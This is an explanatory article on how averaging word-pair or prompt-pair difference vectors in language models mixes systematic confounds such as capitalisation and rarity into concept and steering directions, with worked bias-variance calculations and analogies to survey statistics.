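# Systematic and idiosyncratic confounds in averaged difference vectors

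## What is a difference vector, and why are many of them averaged?

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Much research on these models assumes that a concept such as gender, tense or language corresponds to a direction in the space of those vectors. Researchers usually find this direction by collecting pairs of words that differ in the concept, subtracting one word's vector from the other's within each pair, and averaging the resulting difference vectors. Averaging is meant to remove the other differences between the words in each pair. Unwanted differences that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others cancel out, but a difference that points the same way in most pairs stays in the average alongside the concept, however many pairs are used.

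### One pair of words

Take "king" and "queen". A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and for every token that it can output it holds a vector called the unembedding vector, written γ. LLaMA-2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in each of these vectors. Once the model has read some text x, its internal state is another vector of the same length, λ(x). To score a token y as the next one, the model multiplies λ(x) and γ(y) number by number and adds up the products (the dot product). The softmax rule then turns scores into probabilities:

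P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

The difference vector of the pair is γ(queen) − γ(king). Divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king", take the logarithm, and the part of the softmax that all tokens share drops out:

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

So for any given text, the difference vector determines how strongly the model prefers "queen" to "king". The same holds for any two tokens, even "king" and "carburettor", and nothing in the equation makes this particular vector a gender vector. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) points out that Queen is also a band, so the word turns up in many contexts where "king" does not. A single subtraction captures this difference in usage along with gender.

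### From one pair to a concept

What would make the vector a gender vector is other male and female pairs giving the same direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, made this into a definition. A concept, for them, is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation, and a counterfactual pair is two words that differ in that concept and in nothing else. The concept has a direction γ̄ in the unembedding space if the difference vectors of all its counterfactual pairs lie on one ray:

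γ(second word) − γ(first word) = α γ̄, with α > 0

The number α may vary from pair to pair. The arrow from "king" to "queen" can be longer than the arrow from "man" to "woman", but both have to point in exactly the same direction.

Real difference vectors do not line up exactly, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so they estimate the direction by the mean over n pairs,

γ̃ = (1/n) Σ [ γ(second word of pair i) − γ(first word of pair i) ],

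and then rescale the result to length one. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, split this sum into two, and the split is worth a moment. The mean of the differences equals the mean vector of all the second words minus the mean vector of all the first words. The pairing itself drops out! Match "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen", and the estimate does not move at all. Choosing well-matched pairs helps only because it produces two well-balanced lists of words.

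Park and colleagues applied this to LLaMA-2 7B and 27 concepts. Most of the pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of forty relations with fifty word pairs each. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight of the concepts, among them the four language concepts, and a list of capital cities supplied one more. Both members of a pair had to be single tokens, since a word in several pieces has no unembedding vector of its own. "Princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess", is out for this reason. The restriction is severe: Valois and colleagues found that single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary on most models. What remained for Park and colleagues was small:

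| Concept | Example pair | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| frequent to infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| French to German | ami, Freund | 35 |
| English to French | April, avril | 46 |
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |

About half of the 27 concepts have 21 pairs or fewer. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) applies the same estimator to newer models, small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that the resulting directions lie closer to the high-variance directions of the vocabulary than differences between random tokens do. This result distinguishes concept pairs from random pairs but doesn't identify what the concept pairs have in common.

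### Measuring angles between concepts

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely, regardless of the other. English to French and male to female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English to French and English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be switched to French and to Russian at once.

Ideally, separable concepts would have directions at right angles, but training does not determine the angles between directions. The softmax depends only on the dot products λ(x) · γ(y), so one could stretch the unembedding space along some axis and shrink the internal states along that axis to compensate. The model would give the same probabilities for every text, but the angles between difference vectors would change.

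Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product as any way of measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate one, they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you next to nothing about its value on a separable concept. (The draw is from the vocabulary. In running text the two might well go together.) From this assumption they derive a family of candidates with one free scale per dimension, and they pick the simplest:

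⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) restates an equivalent method, which is to multiply every vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (whitening) and then use ordinary dot products.

Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under this product, but this is weaker evidence than it first seemed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening can make them so without any causal separability. The choice of product determines the length of γ̃ after rescaling and its angles with other directions, but γ̃ is still the average of the same differences.

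### The case for taking the mean

In a footnote, Park and colleagues justify using the mean by citing two earlier papers on word embeddings, the word vectors of older and much simpler models. The papers support this choice to different degrees.

Drozd and colleagues tested averaging on analogy questions, such as what is to "king" as "woman" is to "man". The standard answer is the word whose vector is nearest to king + (woman − man). They replaced the single difference with the average difference over the other pairs in the same relation. On the BATS test set, with embeddings from a method called GloVe, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 44.8% for encyclopedic relations such as country and capital, from 59.9% to 68.8% for grammatical inflections, and only from 10.2% to 11.2% for word formation. Averaging did better in all twelve comparisons across three kinds of embedding and four kinds of relation.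 One exception came from an older Google test set, where GloVe's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 79.1% of all questions.

They also varied the number of pairs, using Russian noun cases, for which they had sets of up to a thousand. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 pairs on average. The plateau could mean that only a systematic error was left, but it could just as well be the ceiling of the nearest-word search. Another of their methods, which also learned to recognise the class of the answer, usually scored higher on the same embeddings.

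The gains in analogy accuracy that Drozd and colleagues measured are good evidence that averaging removes the quirks of single words, but not that the averaged direction contains only the concept. If the second words of all the pairs in a relation share some side property that the first words lack, a direction that includes this property will find the right answers more easily, because the right answers have it too.

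The other paper in the footnote is by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, who asked how parallel the difference vectors within a relation really are. For each BATS relation they computed the average cosine between difference vectors (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles). They then shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing, and computed it again. They also calculated how reliably the true pairs beat the shuffled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are their figures for word2vec, a widely used set of embeddings:

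| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | True against shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, opposites and the like | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The difference vectors of the true pairs are far from parallel, since a cosine of 0.198 means an angle of about 79 degrees. For encyclopedic relations, shuffled pairs score almost as high as true ones, because country names sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the vector from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Much of what the difference vectors share is therefore a difference between two classes of words, including anything that separates those classes besides the intended relation.

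Fournier and colleagues did not test averaging as a remedy for anything. What they contribute is the geometry of the mean. If you scale N difference vectors to length one and average them, the resulting direction has the highest possible total similarity to the set, and its mean cosine with the members is

√( 1/N + (N − 1)/N · c )

where c is the average cosine between members. Put in N = 50 and c = 0.198 and you get 0.46, so vectors that hardly resemble one another can still resemble their mean moderately well. Put in c = 0, for vectors with nothing in common, and you still get 0.14, simply because each vector is part of the mean that it is compared with.

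### What else is in the direction

Park and colleagues compare their concept direction, the unembedding representation, with a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's internal states. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could use maleness as a clue and include it in its direction. They argue that the unembedding representation would not include maleness, and that in this sense it "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation".

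This holds by definition for ideal counterfactual pairs. "King" and "roi" are both male, and "queen" and "reine" are both female. Each pair differs only in language, so how often French writers mention men does not affect the difference.

But the argument applies to pairs that differ in only one concept, while the estimate uses whatever pairs someone managed to collect. Some of the paper's own example pairs differ in more than one way. "Terrible" is rarer than "bad", which is the intended difference, but it is also stronger. "Freund" and "ami" differ in language, but "Freund" is also capitalised, as all German nouns are. Park and colleagues found that their capitalisation direction overlaps with the language directions, except for French to Spanish, and they suggest that differing capitalisation rules may be the reason. Under the ordinary dot product, their direction for word frequency also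 overlaps with many concepts that should be independent of it. We would expect this overlap if the second words in many lists were rarer than the first, though by Park and colleagues' own account an angle in the ordinary geometry need not mean much.

Tokens cause another problem. The French words "bas" and "est" are also fragments of "basalt" and "estuary", so the model uses the same vectors for those words too. Park and colleagues say that they cannot correct for this and that it adds a lot of noise. But the effect may not be purely random. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, so French words probably double as fragments of English ones more often than the reverse. In that case, the disturbance would mostly affect the French side of the pairs.

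Word pairs are far from the ideal, which is easy to overlook. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), which has to build its pairs from images, notes that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and that text avoids this problem. The pair "Ami" and "Freund" suggests that text has the problem too. Correlated concepts can affect both the probe and the mean difference. The correlation comes from the training text for the probe and from the list of pairs for the mean difference.

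### Confounds and gaps

A confound is a property other than the concept that also differs between the members of a pair. The gap is the property's value for the second member minus its value for the first. If a capital initial counts as 1 and a lowercase one as 0, the pair (ami, Freund) has a capitalisation gap of +1.

In a French to German word list, every noun pair of this kind contributes +1, while a pair such as "déjà" and "bereits" contributes 0. Too few ordinary word pairs contribute −1 to balance the nouns. The mean difference in capitalisation is therefore not zero, so capitalisation is correlated with the concept and is a systematic confound.

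The confound from the band Queen, by contrast, varies from pair to pair. The gap in "is also the name of a musical act" is +1 for (king, queen), −1 for (prince, princess), because of the musician Prince, and 0 for most other male and female pairs. A confound that varies like this, with a mean gap of zero, is idiosyncratic. In a list of eleven pairs the gaps may not cancel exactly, but their average tends to get closer to zero as the list grows.

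You can't tell from a single pair whether a confound is systematic or idiosyncratic. If you saw only "ami" and "Freund", the capital letter could be a quirk of one word, just as the band is a quirk of "queen". The answer also depends on the list of pairs. Capitalisation is hardly a confound in French to Spanish pairs, for example, because both languages write common nouns in lower case.

Researchers use the same method on pairs of whole prompts. They average the differences between a model's internal activations to get a steering vector, then add it to those activations to change the model's behaviour. The same caution applies to these vectors. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the direction that leads a model to decline to answer, warns that any other difference between the two sets of prompts can also end up in that direction.

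## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave?

Averaging over enough word pairs removes the association of "queen" with the band Queen from a gender direction, but no ordinary word list removes the capitalization of German nouns such as "Freund" from a French-to-German direction. A short calculation shows why, and gives both the size of the remaining error and the number of pairs at which it becomes the larger part of the total error.

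### Subtraction comes first

Some unwanted content never reaches the average, because the subtraction within each pair has already cancelled it. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a model's internal activation as a sum of parts. The average activation over many short stories about sport might be

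x(sports stories) = sports + stories + centre

where "centre" is the average activation over text of every kind, which is far from zero in models like GPT-2. The average over stories on all themes would be stories + centre. Subtract it, and only "sports" remains.

ojorgensen tried this on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and listed the tokens that each vector favoured most. Before any subtraction, the top eight tokens for fantasy, science fiction and sport were nearly the same, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction of the average over all stories, the sport vector favoured "applause", "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". These are a few anecdotes, and ojorgensen admits to having run no systematic experiment. But they do illustrate the logic of pairing. Whatever both members of a pair share disappears at once, even with a single pair, so averaging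 only has to deal with what they don't share.

### One equation per pair

Write the difference vector of pair i as

d_i = c + b_i f + e_i

Here c is the concept direction and f is the direction of one confound. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The number b_i is the gap, measured by how far it moves the difference vector. If b_i = 0.5, the confound's contribution to the vector is half as long as the concept's. If the language model doesn't represent a property, b_i is zero, however much the two words differ in it. The last term, e_i, holds everything else that differs between the two words, in directions other than f. It has a mean of zero, because any other mean would be another systematic confound and would need its own term like b_i f.

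Take a male to female list and let f be rarity. "Actress" is rarer than "actor", so this pair has a positive gap. But "widow" is more common than "widower", so that gap is negative. Call the mean gap β, where the mean runs over all the pairs that one could have collected in the same way, and not just over those on the list. Each gap then splits into a constant and a deviation, b_i = β + (b_i − β), and the equation becomes

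d_i = (c + βf) + [ (b_i − β) f + e_i ]

The term in round brackets is the same for every pair. The term in square brackets varies from pair to pair and has a mean of zero, so it shrinks towards zero as more pairs are averaged. The mean difference vector therefore tends to c + βf rather than c. Because c and βf are both constant across pairs, the average alone can't separate them, though someone who measured the gap for every pair could try to do so by regression.

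Most confounds are partly systematic and partly idiosyncratic. Rarity has a mean gap, in the round bracket, and a spread around that mean, in the square bracket, and only the spread averages out. For an invented example that the rest of the calculation also uses, let the mean gap β be 0.5 and the standard deviation of the gaps be 1. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 31% of the pairs have a gap below zero, as "widower" and "widow" do. Someone reading the list of pairs would see many exceptions and could easily mistake rarity for harmless noise.

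The reverse mistake is also possible. If the true mean gap were zero and the standard deviation still 1, a list of eleven pairs, like Park and colleagues' gender list, would typically have a mean gap of about 0.3 in either direction, which is more than half the systematic gap in the example.

### How large is the error?

The error of the estimate is the mean difference vector minus c. It consists of βf plus the average of n square brackets. To get the expected squared length of this error, square both parts and add them. The cross term drops out because the square brackets have a mean of zero, and what remains is

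E ‖ mean difference − c ‖² = β² + V/n

V is the total variance of a single difference vector, which is the sum of the variances of its coordinates. Dividing V by n follows the usual rule for the variance of an average of n independent quantities.

In the example, V is 25, of which 1 comes from the spread of the rarity gap and 24 from everything else. The noise in a single difference vector then has a typical length of 5, while the concept has a length of 1. The noise in real word pairs is close to this level. Under the additive model, two difference vectors from the same list have an average cosine of roughly (1 + β²)/(1 + β² + V), which is 0.048 here. Of the types of relation that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec, only synonyms, opposites and similar relations had a lower average cosine.

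| Pairs | β² | V/n | Squared error | Cosine with c | Angle from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25 | 25.25 | 0.195 | 79° |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.516 | 59° |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.816 | 35° |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.886 | 28° |
| no limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.894 | 27° |

The cosines are approximate. Each is the average length along c, which is 1, divided by the typical length of the whole vector, √(1 + β² + V/n).

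Going from 10 to 100 pairs reduces the squared error by 2.25. Going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by another 0.225, and any further pairs can reduce it by at most 0.025 in total. The direction stays at least 27 degrees from the concept no matter how many pairs are averaged.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, tested the V/n part. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept from random reference examples, and it can be computed as the difference between the means of the two sets. They proved that with the concept examples fixed and N references drawn at random, the total variance of this vector is tr(Σ)/N. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all dimensions, so it corresponds to V. They then computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N from 10 to 300 and repeated this ten times, using models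 for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all of them.

Wenkmann and Garreau's examples are not paired, but the rule for the variance is the same. Their measurements cannot confirm the β² part, because they compare the 50 vectors with one another and not with the true concept, and the vectors still agree if all 50 are shifted towards the same confound. A confidence interval, or the agreement between two halves of a list, does not detect β for the same reason. Wenkmann and Garreau also increased the number of concept examples, which generally made the direction more stable, but they warn that a larger concept set "can still be semantically poor".

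### The textbook version

The error formula is a case of the bias-variance decomposition. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a chapter of an open course book on statistics, defines the bias of an estimator as its expected value minus the true value, and its variance as its expected squared distance from its own expected value. It then gives the decomposition:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

This holds for each coordinate of a vector, and the coordinates' contributions add up. The mean difference vector has bias βf, with squared length β², and variance V/n.

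As the chapter points out, an estimator with low variance can still be far from the truth. One that ignores the data and always returns the same number has zero variance. The chapter also describes a fairly harmless bias, which comes from estimating variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by N instead of N − 1. The result is slightly too small on average, but the bias shrinks toward zero as N grows. The bias in a mean difference vector doesn't shrink as pairs are added, and in the example it is 0.5 whether there are ten pairs or ten million.

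How does this fit with a proof that the mean is the best possible steering vector? Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that among all fixed vectors v, the expected difference vector gives the smallest value of

E ‖ (positive activation) − (negative activation) − v ‖²

The proof is correct, but its target is the observed difference, not the concept. In the running example, the contaminated vector c + 0.5f scores 25.00 and the pure concept c scores 25.25, so the pure concept is the worse steering vector by this measure.

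Im and Li also describe an ideal case in which the positive activation is always the negative one plus the same vector v*. The mean then recovers v* exactly, and a single pair would be enough. But if every female word in a list were rarer than its partner by the same amount, v* would include that difference in rarity. Im and Li note that the quality of the dataset can affect the result. In their multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, the mean difference steered a Llama chat model better than three alternatives, two based on principal components and one on a trained classifier. That is a good reason to prefer the mean, but all four methods used the same pairs, so the comparison can't show whether those pairs contained a confound.

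### The crossover count

Variance is the larger part of the error in a short list and bias is the larger part in a long one. They are equal when V/n = β², so the crossover count is

n = V / β²

In the example, the crossover comes at 25/0.25 = 100 pairs. The squared error there is twice β², so adding more pairs can at most halve it. With ten times as many pairs, the squared error is within 10% of its minimum.

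Because β enters as a square, halving the mean gap quadruples the crossover count. With V kept at 25:

| Mean gap β | Crossover count | Final angle from c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 6° |
| 0.25 | 400 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 100 | 27° |
| 1 | 25 | 45° |

A single weak confound therefore matters little in a short list. Several together can matter, because the squares of their mean gaps add up if their directions are at right angles. Five confounds with a mean gap of 0.2 each leave a squared error of 0.20, almost as much as the 0.25 left by the single gap of 0.5.

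The lists that Park and colleagues used all have fewer than 100 pairs, but this doesn't show that noise was their main problem, because V may be much smaller than 25. If difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.198, as Fournier and colleagues found for encyclopedic relations, V would be about 5 and, for the same β, the crossover would be at about 20 pairs. The two papers used different vectors and word lists, and the real β is unknown, so this calculation is only a reason not to rely on the figure of 100.

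### The error along the confound

There is a second crossover, and it comes much sooner. So far the error has covered every dimension of the space. For someone who wants to know whether a gender direction also tracks rarity, only the error along f matters, and the only noise along f is the spread of the gaps. With σ for the standard deviation of the gaps, the squared error along f is

β² + σ²/n = 0.25 + 1/n

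Along the confound, the bias and noise parts of the error are equal at n = 1/0.25 = 4 pairs. With more pairs, bias is the larger part in that direction, but noise still makes up most of the total error up to 100 pairs.

| Pairs | Squared error along f | Squared error in all other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.024 |

The difference arises because 24 of the 25 units of variance lie in other directions. If that noise spread evenly over the other 4,095 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, each would have a squared error of about 0.00006 at 100 pairs, more than four thousand times smaller than the error along f. Noise of this sort makes the estimate point less clearly at any property, while the bias turns it toward one other property in particular.

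Between 4 and 100 pairs, adding pairs greatly improves the estimate but barely reduces the error along the rarity direction. Going from 10 pairs to 100 lowers the squared error from 2.75 to 0.50, and only 0.09 of that drop comes from the rarity direction.

### Why a mean gap is a correlation

A non-zero mean gap and a correlation with the concept are the same fact. Give every word in the list a label x, which is 0 for the first member of a pair and 1 for the second, and let z be the value of the confound for that word. Half the labels are 1, so the covariance of x and z over all the words is

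mean(xz) − mean(x) · mean(z) = ½ z̄₂ − ½ · ½ (z̄₁ + z̄₂) = ¼ (z̄₂ − z̄₁)

where z̄₁ and z̄₂ are the means of z for the first and second words. The difference z̄₂ − z̄₁ is the mean gap of the list, so the covariance is a quarter of the mean gap. To turn it into a correlation, divide by the standard deviation of x, which is ½, and by that of z, written s:

correlation = (mean gap) / (2s)

The mean gap is zero exactly when the correlation is zero. Suppose a French to German list has ten pairs, six of which are nouns like "ami" and "Freund", and only the German nouns have capitals. The mean gap in capitals is 0.6. Six of the twenty words have a capital, so the standard deviation s is about 0.46, and the correlation between being German and having a capital is about 0.65.

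Econometricians call this problem omitted-variable bias. *Omitted Variable Bias*, a section of an open econometrics textbook, gives two conditions for it. The omitted variable must be correlated with the variable of interest, and it must affect the outcome. For word pairs, the variable of interest is the label x and the outcome is the word's vector, so the confound must have a non-zero mean gap and the language model must represent it.

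The textbook's example is about class size and test scores in school districts. When class size is the only predictor in the regression, each extra student per teacher goes with a score 2.28 points lower. But districts with larger classes also tend to have more pupils who are still learning English, and these pupils score lower on average. Adding the percentage of English learners to the regression reduces the figure for class size to 1.10 points. Each extra student per teacher goes with about 1.8 more percentage points of English learners (inferred from the regression results), and each of those percentage points goes with a score 0.65 points lower. The product of these two numbers is the other 1.18 points, which came from omitting English learners from the first regression.

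The product βf has the same structure. The confound's effect on the vector is f, and β is how much more of the confound the second words have. The textbook gives the limit of the estimate as

true effect + ρ · σ_u / σ_X

where ρ is the correlation between the variable of interest X and an error term u that contains the omitted variable. Put in the word-pair values along f, with ρ = β/(2s), σ_u = s and σ_X = ½, and the second term comes out as β. The textbook adds that more observations cannot solve the problem. The opposite case is in *Introductory Econometrics*, another textbook: if the omitted variables are uncorrelated with the included ones, the regression estimate is unbiased. An idiosyncratic confound is an omitted variable of this harmless kind.

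*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from pairs of image-generator prompts like "a young woman" and "an old man". The resulting vector changed both age and gender in the pictures. If every pair looked like this, age and gender would be perfectly correlated, and adding more such pairs could not separate them. Pairs like "a young person" and "an old person" gave a cleaner edit, but the improved version also averaged only over the words for age, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

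The confound can also come from how a model happens to fail. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a vector that contrasts a model's successes with its failures will capture a preference for a label if the failures fall mostly on one answer label.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and sorted the instructions into five groups by topic. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed data, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction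 from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic very probably caused the drop.

If the topic and concept parts of the vector were at right angles and noise were negligible, a cosine of 0.849 would mean that the topic part was 1.6 times as long as the concept part. Xenos and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and they subtracted the average of all the concept means from each concept's mean instead of subtracting within pairs. But the two datasets had the same number of examples, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference between them.

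### When pairs are not independent

The term V/n assumes n independent pairs. Suppose someone combines each of ten male words with each of ten female words to get 100 pairs. The pairing doesn't affect the mean, so the average over all 100 pairs is exactly the same as the average over ten matched pairs. The squared error is therefore still 2.75, not the 0.50 that the formula gives for n = 100.

Partial overlap has a smaller effect. If pairs come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, a list of n pairs is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent pairs. For example, ten word pairs, each used in ten sentence templates, give 100 prompt pairs. If r is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 18 independent pairs, and the squared error is about 1.6. *The Contrast Order* (2026), a paper on measuring image quality, describes the same effect for pixels, where the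 estimate stays unbiased but its variance falls more slowly because it depends on the effective number of independent samples.

Dependence affects only the variance. The bias is still β, and the crossover still comes at 100 effective pairs, or about 550 actual pairs in the template example. However, if the pairs come from several sources with different mean gaps, β depends on the mix of sources.

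### When effects do not add up

The additive model gives rarity the same effect on a male word as on a female one. Suppose instead that being female and being rare have some joint effect h, so that a word's vector contains c·x + f·z + h·x·z. The difference vector of a pair, leaving out the noise, is then

c + (z₂ − z₁) f + z₂ h

If every pair is perfectly matched for rarity, so that z₂ = z₁, the term with f disappears but the term with h remains. If all the words on the list are rare, with z = 1, and h has length 0.3 and is at right angles to c, the squared error levels off at 0.09. The average then correctly reflects the gender difference among rare words, which may not be the same as the difference among common ones. Matching within pairs can't fix this, because the list would also have to include common words, and even then its average would fall between the two differences.

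Balancing a list on word frequency can also fail because of how the gap is measured. A step from common to rare may move the vector further than a step from rare to very rare. The average frequency gap could then be exactly zero while β is not, because β depends on movement in the vector space rather than on corpus counts.

ojorgensen's sums also take additivity for granted. The lists of top tokens fit it, but they would probably look much the same with a moderate joint effect.

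### When concept and confound overlap

If c and f are not at right angles, the bias still has length β and the squared error is still β² + V/n. But the angle between the estimate and the concept changes, because part of the bias now lies along c. Suppose the cosine between c and f is 0.6 and β is 0.5 as before. In the long run, the estimate has a component of 1.3 along c and 0.4 at right angles to it, so it is 17 degrees from the concept, compared with 27 when c and f are at right angles. With a cosine of −0.6, the component along c is only 0.7, and the angle grows to 30 degrees.

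A positive overlap between the confound and the concept helps the steering vector's direction, but it would make this vector 30% too long along the concept. It also makes the concept and the confound harder to tell apart. Orthogonality does not guarantee independence either. Xenos and colleagues cite recent work in which making two directions orthogonal did not make the behaviours independent.

All these lengths and angles are defined by the ordinary dot product. Under Park and colleagues' causal inner product, the same pairs have a different β and V, and so a different crossover count.

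## Why can more pairs make a contaminated direction look more certain?

Researchers often judge a concept direction by how little it changes when they compute it from different pairs. Adding pairs makes almost any direction more stable, even a contaminated one, because each new batch of similar pairs has the same bias. A direction computed from 1,000 pairs can therefore look almost perfectly stable and still contain a good deal besides the concept.

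### An interval that closes on the wrong value

In the invented male to female list, the second words are rarer than the first by 0.5 on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1. The concept direction c contains no rarity, so its true value along the rarity direction f is 0. Suppose a researcher measures how far each difference vector extends along f, takes the mean, and puts the usual 95% interval of ±1.96/√n around it. A typical list gives these results:

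| Pairs | 95% interval along f | Chance that the interval contains 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 ± 0.62 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.5 ± 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 ± 0.06 | practically zero |

With ten pairs, the interval runs from −0.12 to 1.12, which is wide but includes the right answer, 0. With 100 pairs, it runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and 0 lies well outside it. The last column shows the share of lists whose interval would contain 0. If the interval were valid for the concept, this share would be 95% in every row.

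The interval is calculated correctly, and in 95% of lists it contains 0.5, the mean gap among pairs of this kind. But reading it as an interval for the concept is a mistake.

### Two halves of the same list

Few researchers would compute that interval, because they would have to suspect rarity first. A more general check is to split the list at random, average each half, and take the cosine between the two means. Under the additive model it is roughly

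(1 + β²) / (1 + β² + 2V/n)

The 2 appears because each half has only n/2 pairs. The table below shows how well the halves agree when V is 25, as before. The third column is for a clean list, which has the same noise but a mean gap of zero.

| Pairs in the whole list | Cosine between halves | Same, for a clean list | Cosine of the contaminated mean with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.516 |
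| 100 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.816 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.886 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 0.894 |

With few pairs, the means of the two halves agree with each other less than the full mean agrees with the concept, because each half is noisier than the whole. The two values are equal at about 250 pairs. Beyond that, the agreement between halves overstates the agreement with the concept, because it keeps rising toward 1 while the full mean's cosine with the concept levels off at 0.894.

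The contaminated list also scores higher than the clean one at every size, because the confound gives the two halves one more thing in common. A researcher who chose between the two lists by consistency would therefore choose the contaminated one.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree, from validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. For a mean difference vector, the two multiply:

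cosine with c = (cosine between c + βf and c) × (cosine between the mean and c + βf)

The first factor, the validity, is 0.894 whatever the number of pairs. The second, a measure of reliability, is 0.58 at 10 pairs, 0.91 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000. At 100 pairs, the product is 0.894 × 0.913 = 0.816. Splitting the list in half estimates only the second factor, and adding pairs of the same kind improves only that factor.

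### The big data paradox

Survey statisticians have studied the same problem in much larger samples. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, named it the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He starts from an identity for the error of any sample mean:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √( (1 − q)/q ) × σ

Here q is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers over the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N for a population of N people, or about 0.00007 for 230 million eligible voters.

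For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, had answered such a survey. The middle term is then √99, or about 9.95, and σ is about 0.5 in a close race. Even with so small a ρ, the estimate of Trump's share would be too low by 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, although the conventional 95% margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.07 points. According to Meng, a true random sample of about 400 people would have the same mean squared error.

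In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found the paradox in two large surveys from 2021. A third survey, with far fewer respondents, was much more accurate. All three asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, so the results could be checked against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses given.

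| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count had errors too, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimates would still be 14 to 20 points too high. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 a week of the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

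The error came partly from who answered. People without a college degree were less likely to have been vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low, even after weighting. The Census survey did weight its answers by education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Correcting known imbalances doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are small.

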